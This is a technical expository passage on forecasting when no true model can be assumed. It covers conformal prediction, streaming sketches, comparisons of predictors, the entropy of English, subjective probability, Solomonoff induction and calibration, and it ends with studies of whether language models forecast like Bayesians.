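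This proof does not use a model of the sales, and the guarantee holds however bad the forecast of 100 is, though a bad forecast makes the region wide. The 95% is an average over all the records the shop might have had, so coverage on rainy days, for example, may be below 95%. Datta and colleagues therefore place the method in the tradition of Dawid's and Vovk's work on forecasting, as a way to calibrate forecasts by ranks, separate from updating on a generative model.

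Conformal prediction depends on exchangeability. If sales grow every day, tomorrow's error will always be the largest so far, and the region will miss every time. Chanda and colleagues doubt that the method suits M-open data, because it assumes that future data resemble past data. Clarke and Chanda still use it as a purely empirical procedure, reporting the region without claiming how often it will contain the outcome. This is legitimate but gives up the method's main advantage.

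Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an adaptive version in 2021 that works for arbitrary sequences. It changes the level after each outcome. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the region missed the outcome in round $t$ and 0 if it did not, and let γ be a small step size:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-e_t)$$

A miss lowers the level, which widens the next region, and a success raises the level slightly. Adding up these changes over $T$ rounds shows that the miss rate, the average of $e_t$, differs from α by exactly $(\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1})/(\gamma T)$. If the level falls to zero or below, the region includes every possible value and cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it reaches one, the region is empty and must miss, so the level falls. The level therefore stays bounded, and the miss rate approaches α on every sequence as $T$ grows. With a target of 0.1, a starting level of 0.1 and γ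 = 0.05, the miss rate is within 0.019 of the target after 1,000 rounds.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because regions that contain everything on nine days out of ten and nothing on the tenth also have a miss rate of 10%. For the shop with growing sales, every finite region misses, so with a 5% target the adaptive method would give an unlimited region on about 19 days in 20. The shop would do better with a different score, such as the distance from the previous day's sales. As with regret, the guarantee holds for every sequence, but whether it is useful depends on the forecasts.

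### Sketches of a stream

A forecaster who cannot store a whole stream can keep a sketch, a small summary that a computer can update with each new item and use to answer certain questions about the stream. The Count-Min sketch estimates how often each item has occurred. It uses several hash functions, which are rules that assign each possible item to one of a few boxes. Each function has its own row of boxes, and every arriving item adds one to its box in each row. Different items sometimes share a box, so an item's count in a box may be too high but never too low. The estimate for an item is therefore the smallest of its counts.

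Clarke and Chanda estimate how often each letter appears in the stream A B C A A C D B D A, using five hash functions and three boxes in each row. The estimates for A, B and D are correct, at 4, 2 and 2. The estimate for C is 4 instead of 2 because C shares a box with another letter in every row.

If the computer picks the hash functions at random, the error is probably small whatever the stream contains. For example, five rows of about 2,700 boxes each are enough to keep the overestimate for any given item below 0.1% of the length of the stream, with probability at least 99%. This probability comes from the random choice of hash functions and does not describe the data. Chanda and colleagues extend the method to continuous values by dividing the range of values into intervals, and predict the next value using the mean or median of the estimated distribution. The error bound applies only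 to the counts so far, so it does not imply that the prediction will be good.

### Twelve predictors on six data sets

Clarke and Chanda compared 12 predictors on six data sets that they regard as plausibly M-open. Two predictors used the Shtarkov solution with normal experts, three used Gaussian processes (flexible priors over functions), two used Dirichlet processes, four used the Count-Min sketch, and one was a Bayesian form of conformal prediction. Several differed only in whether they used a "representative set", a limited number of cluster centres that replace the full record.

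Each predictor gave a single value for the next observation, and Clarke and Chanda calculated its average absolute error over the stream. They then repeated the calculation with increasing amounts of normal noise added to the data. They preferred predictors whose error was low without noise and rose slowly as noise increased. If the error stayed flat, they counted that against the predictor, as a sign that it was insensitive to the data.

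On the first 10,000 rows of a file of Walmart sales, with the price multiplied by the quantity, the two medians from the Count-Min sketch did best. On 10,000 prices from shopping malls in Istanbul, two of the Gaussian process methods and the sketch median that used a representative set did best. The curves of the Shtarkov, Dirichlet and conformal predictors were flat on both data sets. Clarke and Chanda gave a predictor a point for each data set on which they judged it a top performer. The median that reads the stream once got five points out of six. The median with a representative set and the three Gaussian process methods got two points each, and the others got none.

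They call this scoring heuristic and subjective, and say that nobody can yet compare methods systematically over all M-open data. Having tried only the simplest Shtarkov and conformal methods, they also warn against discarding the methods that scored worse.

There are further reasons for caution. Absolute error favours the medians over running averages such as the Shtarkov predictor, and sales figures often include a few very large values that pull an average away from a typical sale. A curve could also be flat because the predictor's errors are already so large that the added noise hardly changes them. And if the rows of a sales file are in no particular order, they may behave much like draws from a fixed distribution. A running median would then do well regardless of one's view on whether such sources have a probability law.

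The comparison is fair by the prequential principle, since it uses only predictions and outcomes. But it omits methods that combine several predictors by their past success, although the 12 predictors could have served as the experts. The guarantees for log loss would not apply directly to absolute error, where the regret can grow with the length of the stream. The regret per observation would still be small over 10,000 observations if the errors were bounded, and the forecaster would not have needed to know in advance whether the medians or the Gaussian processes would do better.

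## Whether probability can describe very complex sources

Literature is harder to describe with probability than sales figures and prices, which statisticians model every day. Kolmogorov (1968), one of the founders of modern probability theory, raised this difficulty in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, first published in Russian in 1965, where he asked what it means to measure the information in *War and Peace*. The usual measure is the negative logarithm of a message's probability, so the novel would need a probability. Kolmogorov thought this made sense for a stream of congratulatory telegrams, which are numerous and nearly unrelated, so that frequencies in a long record can approximate probabilities. But there is only one *War and Peace*, and he doubted that it was reasonable to put it into a set of "possible novels" and postulate a distribution over them.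 The alternative was to treat its scenes as a random sequence whose connections fade within a few pages, and he does not seem to have liked that any better.

Claude Shannon measured the predictability of English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He had a person guess a passage one character at a time, counting the space as a 27th letter, and recorded how many guesses each character took. With the previous 100 characters visible, the person's first guess was right 80 times out of 100. The list of guess counts contains as much information as the passage, because an exact copy of the guesser could rebuild the passage from it. From the frequencies of the counts, Shannon calculated that the entropy of English (an ideal forecaster's average log loss, in bits per character) lies between 0.6 and 1.3. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a character would have 4.75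 if all 27 were equally likely. He treated the frequencies in his samples as probabilities, and warned that the figures for longer passages become "more erratic and uncertain" and depend more on the type of text.

Kolmogorov avoided the need for a probability distribution by defining the complexity of a single object as the length of the shortest program that produces it. He expected different reasonable programming methods to give values for *War and Peace* within hundreds of bits of each other. Under this definition, guessing tests give an upper estimate of a text's complexity for a reader who already knows the language and the style. Tests in Moscow gave estimates of 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character.

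Bertrand Clarke's papers use literature as an example of M-open data. Clarke and Chanda imagine turning the world's great literature into one string of characters and trying to predict the next great work. They allow that some of the forecasts might be better than trivial, but think that probably no model, or even optimal predictor, could usefully predict the next great novel. Clarke and Yao treat Shakespeare's complete works as a sequence of letters and hold that no analysis, however sophisticated, would enable anyone to generate a 155th sonnet. (He published 154.)

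If generating the sonnet means predicting its exact text, probability fails this standard even for coins. A fair coin has as good a probability law as any source, but nobody can predict the exact sequence of 600 tosses, because each possible sequence has probability $2^{-600}$. A sonnet has about 600 characters. At one bit per character, a forecaster who knew Shakespeare's habits perfectly would give the 155th sonnet about the same probability, roughly one in $10^{181}$. Someone who treated all 27 characters as equally likely would give it one in $10^{859}$. The first probability is about $10^{678}$ times higher, but still far too small for the forecaster to predict the poem. So failing to predict a particular text doesn't show that its source lacks a law. A fairer test is whether forecasters can beat a naive guess character by character, as Shannon's guesser plainly could.

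### Data outside every stochastic process

Clarke and Chanda assumed that M-open data come from outside the class of stochastic processes. Data cannot confirm this, because every sequence of outcomes fits some stochastic process. The simplest one gives that exact sequence probability one. It therefore gives probability one to each opening stretch of the sequence and zero to any other opening stretch, so the probabilities for shorter and longer stretches agree, as Kolmogorov's consistency conditions require.

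Forecasters cannot easily get outside the class either, because any complete rule for forecasting step by step determines exactly one stochastic process. Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea proved this in 1949 for outcomes of any kind, including real numbers. The process comes from multiplying the stated probabilities along each path. Suppose the rule gives heads 1/2 on the first toss and then gives every repeat 0.8. Two heads get 0.40, three heads get 0.32, and two heads followed by a tail get 0.08. The last two figures add up to the first, and this always works because the next-step probabilities add up to one. So a forecaster may be convinced that online sales follow no law, but anyone who has a rule for stating the probability of each next sale given the earlier ones is using a stochastic process. (The Shtarkov forecast avoids this only by being a different distribution for each planned length of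 the game.)

The claim that a source lies outside all processes might still mean something. It could mean that no probabilities are correct for what the source would have done if events had gone differently. Similarly, the infra-Bayesian hypothesis that every second toss lands heads assigns no probabilities to the other tosses, and a hypothesis about a novelist could assign none to which scene the novelist will write next. But a record contains only what happened, so it can neither confirm nor refute such a claim.

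For prediction, it matters whether anyone can pick out a useful process in advance. We can now write down a process that was certain to produce *War and Peace*, but in 1860, before Tolstoy had begun it, nobody could have told that process apart from those certain to produce other books. A forecaster who mixed them all would have given the right one a tiny weight, so the regret bound would have allowed a large loss. The strong sense of M-open, in which no law can usefully be assumed, is therefore best understood as a claim about what forecasters can find out.

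### Laws too complex to write down

On one view, every source has a law, and the law of novels is just too complicated for anyone to state. The best evidence is that forecasts of text keep improving as they use more of the preceding text. Shannon put the uncertainty at 4.03 bits per character for someone who knows only how common each character is, 3.32 for someone who also sees the previous character, and at most 1.3 for someone who sees the previous 100. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) extended the measurement with four language models, which are programs trained to give probabilities for the next word or word fragment. On web pages, the average log loss was within Shannon's range at 100 characters and still falling slowly at about 10,000, which is several pages of a book. By counting pairs of characters, they also found a weak statistical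 dependence between characters thousands of places apart. Such long-range dependence is evidence against treating a text as a series of scenes that soon become independent of each other, and is what one would expect if writing had regularities that nobody has yet written down.

Clarke and Yao describe a case in which a law might exist but never be found. Suppose every new sample in an experiment creates new dependencies among the measurements, and only a further experiment, with dependencies of its own, could untangle them. The analyst might be able to write down the model's main features but would never have enough data to complete it.

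No failure could count against this view, since a defender can always reply that the true law is more complex than the models tried so far. Successes do not establish it either. For three of the four language models, the uncertainty implied by the model's forecasts nearly equalled its actual loss at long contexts. This would happen if the models were close to the true distribution, but Scheibner and colleagues note other possible explanations. For a forecaster, the belief that a law exists is useful mainly as a reason to keep looking for better models.

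### Probabilities as beliefs

De Finetti wrote in the preface to his *Theory of Probability* that probability does not exist. He meant that a probability is the price at which a particular person would bet, not a property of the world. Someone halfway through a novel can state a price for the heroine being married by the last page, and the rules of coherence apply to that price however the author wrote the book. On this view no source is too complex for probability, because probabilities describe a person's opinions rather than the source. Every reader then has a version of Kolmogorov's distribution over possible novels, as far as their opinions go.

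De Finetti's representation theorem explains why statisticians can nevertheless talk about unknown laws. If a forecaster regards an endless series of coin tosses as exchangeable, the probabilities they give to sequences with $s$ heads in $n$ tosses must have the form

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,d\pi(\theta)$$

for some distribution π, just as if the coin had an unknown bias θ with π as its prior. An M-closed analysis of the coin can therefore be perfectly sensible for someone who does not believe that coins have true laws.

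The letters of a novel are not exchangeable, as anyone can see by comparing "the" with "hte". A reader might regard Shakespeare's sonnets as exchangeable with each other, and the theorem would then supply something like an unknown law of his sonnets. It needs a series that could go on forever, though, and Shakespeare stopped. (With finite series it can fail outright. If an urn holds one white and one coloured ball and someone draws both, the order is irrelevant, but no mixture of independent draws can rule out getting the same colour twice.)

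De Finetti's answer is general because it requires so little of a forecaster. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) describes this subjectivist view as the standard position among Bayesians. On this view, rationality requires coherent beliefs and updating by Bayes's rule, but it does not constrain the prior, which expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others. Kadane's forecaster who is certain of rain on odd-numbered days meets these requirements. Anyone who wants accurate forecasts still has to decide which beliefs to have. Nobody has a full set of beliefs about the next three million characters of a novel. A formula or a computer can supply the probabilities, but then it is unclear whose beliefs they represent.

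### Probability as a tool for prediction

Jorma Rissanen, who introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978, thought that analysts should not assume their data came from any distribution. He used probabilities to encode data. A good code gives an outcome of probability $p$ a codeword of about $-\log_2 p$ bits, and any code that can be decoded unambiguously also defines probabilities. Choosing a model is then the same as choosing a code, and the best model gives the shortest description of the model and the data together.

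Writing down each of the 100 tosses of the self-repeating coin, which contained 79 repeats and 20 switches, takes 100 bits. A code based on an unknown repeat probability with a uniform prior takes one bit for the first toss and about 75 for the rest, which saves about 24 bits. The saving depends only on the recorded tosses, so it would be the same even if the coin followed no law. The principle also deals with the process that was certain to produce *War and Peace*. Given that process, the novel takes no bits, but a description of the process has to contain the whole novel.

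Peter Grünwald, who developed the theory further, also treats models as tools that can be useful when false. His work on hypercompression shows that this usefulness has limits, since a mixture that describes the data in few bits can give bad answers to other questions. Clarke and Chanda take a similar approach, using Gaussian processes to make point predictions even though they reject stochastic processes as an account of M-open sources. They warn that the posterior's convergence must not lead an analyst to assume a true model without noticing. They expect modest interpretations, in which an analyst identifies what the good predictors have in common, such as which explanatory variables they use, without claiming to have found a model.

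This is probably the most useful position for someone who has to forecast, because it requires only what the forecaster can check. But a short description of the past does not guarantee a short description of what comes next, as the coin whose bias changes after 1,000 tosses shows. Anyone who relies on a code because it has worked is still assuming that some regularity in the source will last, though this is much weaker than assuming a true model.

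### Testing forecasts by betting

In their 2001 book *Probability and Finance*, Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk define probability using the betting test, in which a gambler, Sceptic, bets at Forecaster's prices without going into debt. The probability of an event is the least money Sceptic can start with and be sure of having £1 if the event happens. Suppose Forecaster prices each toss of a coin at one half. Sceptic can start with 25p, stake everything on heads twice, and have £1 if both tosses land heads, so the probability of two heads is 0.25, without any assumption about the coin.

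Forecaster also does not have to offer bets on everything, and might offer them only on whether the next chapter contains a death. Events that those bets do not settle then have an upper and a lower probability, which can differ. So a critic could test a forecaster of novels without first defining the set of possible novels.

Bettors have played such a game with English prose. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) describes how Cover and Roger King used gambling in 1978 to estimate the entropy of the text Shannon had used, and puts the upper bound at 1.25 bits per character. If the odds treat all 27 characters as equally likely, a gambler who divides the money according to their own probabilities multiplies it by 27 times the probability they gave to the character that appears. At a loss of 1.25 bits per character, the gambler's capital grows about elevenfold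 with each character, a figure calculated from only the bets and the text.

The game cannot supply the forecasts. It exposes bad ones only if somebody finds a winning strategy against them, so a forecaster who has survived so far may have done so only because the gamblers were poor.

### A list of every computable model

In a weakly M-open problem the true law is missing from the list. Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964 contains a bold remedy, which is to list every law that a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many programs, but one can number them and give each computable law $\mu_i$ a positive weight $w_i$. As Sterkenburg explains, the forecaster then gives any opening stretch $x$ of the sequence the probability

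$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x)$$

where $\mu_i(x)$ is the probability of that stretch under law $i$. If the data follow any computable law, that law has a grain of truth in this mixture, so the forecasts approach the true probabilities by the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. If the data follow no law, the regret bound still holds. On every sequence, the forecaster's total log loss exceeds that of any given computable forecaster by at most $\ln(1/w_i)$.

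A natural scheme halves the weight for each extra bit of program length, and the bound can then be very loose. *War and Peace* has about three million characters in English, or four million bits at 1.3 bits each. If a good law of novels took ten million bits to write, the mixture could lose up to 14 million bits on the book and still satisfy the bound. Treating all 27 characters as equally likely would lose about the same. The bound would become useful only over a large library.

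Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no program can predict every computable source well. Suppose a program assigns a probability to each possible next outcome, and a source always produces an outcome to which the program gave one half or less. This source is computable too, since it only has to run the program and choose such an outcome. The program's log loss on it is at least 0.69 per outcome, while a rival program that copies the source has zero loss. The coin that alternated forever was such a source for Laplace's rule. Adding the rival to the mixture creates a new program, and another source can be constructed against it in the same way.

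A mixture over all computable laws must therefore be uncomputable. A computer cannot list exactly these laws, because some programs run forever without giving an answer and no general method can tell which. Solomonoff and Leonid Levin avoided this problem by also admitting programs that may stop producing output. A computer can list this larger set. The probabilities may then add up to less than one, since a program might print 001 and then nothing more, but a computer can approximate the probability of any sequence from below.

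The forecasts are harder to approximate, because each is a ratio of two such probabilities. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that a computer can't approximate the ratio from below. The approximations converge, but the next one may be worse than the last, and the user never knows how close the current one is. Anyone who needs a forecast has to stop at some point. If a fixed rule decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary program, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

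The forecasts also depend on the programming language. An ordinary language has a shorter program for printing zeros forever than for printing ten zeros followed by ones, but one can design a language in which the reverse is true. Defenders of the method reply that mixtures based on different languages converge as data accumulate. To the objection that the method is uncomputable, they reply that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that defenders cannot rely on both replies, because different computable approximations do not always converge with each other. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, notes that minimum description length can be regarded as a computable approximation, though the available compression methods limit its power.

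There is also no guarantee that the source is computable. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that Nature was not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

Probability can describe the sources in these arguments, though they may sound perverse. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) constructs a random source for which the Bayesian forecaster is miscalibrated. When the forecaster's probability of rain is one half or less, the true probability is the forecast plus one half. When the forecast is above one half, the true probability is one minus the forecast. Rain therefore falls on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%. This source is a valid stochastic process, but the forecaster's prior excludes it because it is defined using the forecaster's own probabilities.

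Dawid reached a more encouraging result in the same year. Any two computable forecasters will agree in the long run if both are calibrated on every selection of days that a program could make in advance. If one kept giving rain a probability at least 0.1 higher than the other did, a program could pick out those days, and the frequency of rain on them could not match both sets of forecasts. So where some computable forecaster is calibrated in this way, the record alone determines what the long-run forecasts should be, and nobody has to assume a law. But on some sequences no computable forecaster is. Belot's player, who chooses the weather for long enough to spoil a forecaster's calibration, could do this to every computable forecaster in turn, because they can be numbered.

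### Calibration without knowledge

Oakes's source depends on knowing the forecast, so calibration becomes possible if the forecaster chooses partly at random and the source cannot see the draw. Dean Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which wins if the forecaster may not randomise. They found a randomised method that is almost certain to become calibrated on every sequence of outcomes, where the only probabilities are those of the forecaster's own draws. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the opponent in such games as seeing everything the forecaster does except the randomisation. They prove that against this opponent the calibration error, beyond a small tolerance, cannot in general shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds.

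A simple version of the method uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each forecast, the forecaster keeps a balance, which is the number of rainy days on which they used it minus the number of rainy days that forecast implied. The balance at 0% can't be negative and the balance at 100% can't be positive. So either some forecast has a balance of zero, and the forecaster can use it, or some forecast has a positive balance and the next one up has a negative balance. Suppose 40% has a balance of 6 and 50% has a balance of -3. The forecaster then announces 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3.

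We weight each expected change in a balance by the size of that balance. Rain then adds $6\times0.6\times\tfrac13=1.2$ to the imbalance at 40% and removes $3\times0.5\times\tfrac23=1.0$ at 50%. A dry day removes 0.8 at 40% and adds 1.0 at 50%. The total rises by 0.2 either way, so Nature's choice of weather doesn't affect it. The errors per day stay within a limit set by the spacing of the forecasts, and closer spacing lowers that limit.

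The method uses no meteorology. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything, because a forecaster who knows nothing can be well calibrated whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart (2023) make the same point with an example in which rain falls every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

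More elaborate tests have a similar problem. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a test covers a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who knew the true law would almost certainly pass it, someone who knows the test but not the law can almost certainly pass it too by randomising their forecasts. Comparing forecasters with each other is more informative. The forecaster who always says 50% could not have matched the other forecaster's total score by randomising.

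### Language models as a test

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, which makes it a stochastic process over texts. It therefore provides a distribution over possible novels, which Kolmogorov doubted anyone could reasonably postulate. Its forecasts are good enough to make such a law plainly useful for predicting prose. Verse is harder to predict, and Scheibner and colleagues found clearly higher losses on poems than on web pages or Wikipedia. In a 2024 experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, readers saw ten poems, half by a well-known poet such as Shakespeare and half by a language model imitating that poet, and did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart. If a 155th sonnet means a poem that ordinary readers would take for Shakespeare's, Clarke and Yao's claim no longer holds. If it means the poem he would have written next, the claim holds, but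 the same claim would also be true of coin tosses. Clarke and Chanda's next great novel is harder to judge, partly because later readers decide what was great. Either way, literature is a poor example of a source for which no law can usefully be assumed. It remains weakly M-open, since nobody thinks that any of these models is the true law of literature.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) also tested whether language models update like Bayesians on data in their prompts. They used the martingale property, which any Bayesian forecaster of exchangeable data must satisfy. It requires the current forecast to equal the average of the forecasts the system would make if given more data drawn from its own predictions. Laplace's rule, for example, has this property. After seven heads in ten tosses, it forecasts heads with probability 8/12.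 Its next forecast will be 9/13 with probability 8/12 or 8/13 with probability 4/12, which averages 8/12. The researchers gave models 50 simulated tosses and had them generate more. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference, with GPT-4 the main exception, but over 100 they strayed from it more often. With normally distributed numbers, all but one model strayed, and the researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

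Later results are more mixed. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Its probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled, which is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) presents evidence that larger models come closer to Bayes's rule. But when Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) compared seven models with Laplace's rule over 100 tosses in *BayesBench*, the small models often stayed too close to one half and the larger ones often overshot towards 0 or 1. All of these models are older or much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. Despite these failures, a model's forecasts for a run of tosses still define a stochastic process. The order of the tosses matters in that process, so by de Finetti's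 theorem it cannot be described as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Such a process may be a reasonable way to predict written text, where a list of tosses can break off or turn into something else at any point, but Laplace's rule is better for predicting an actual coin.
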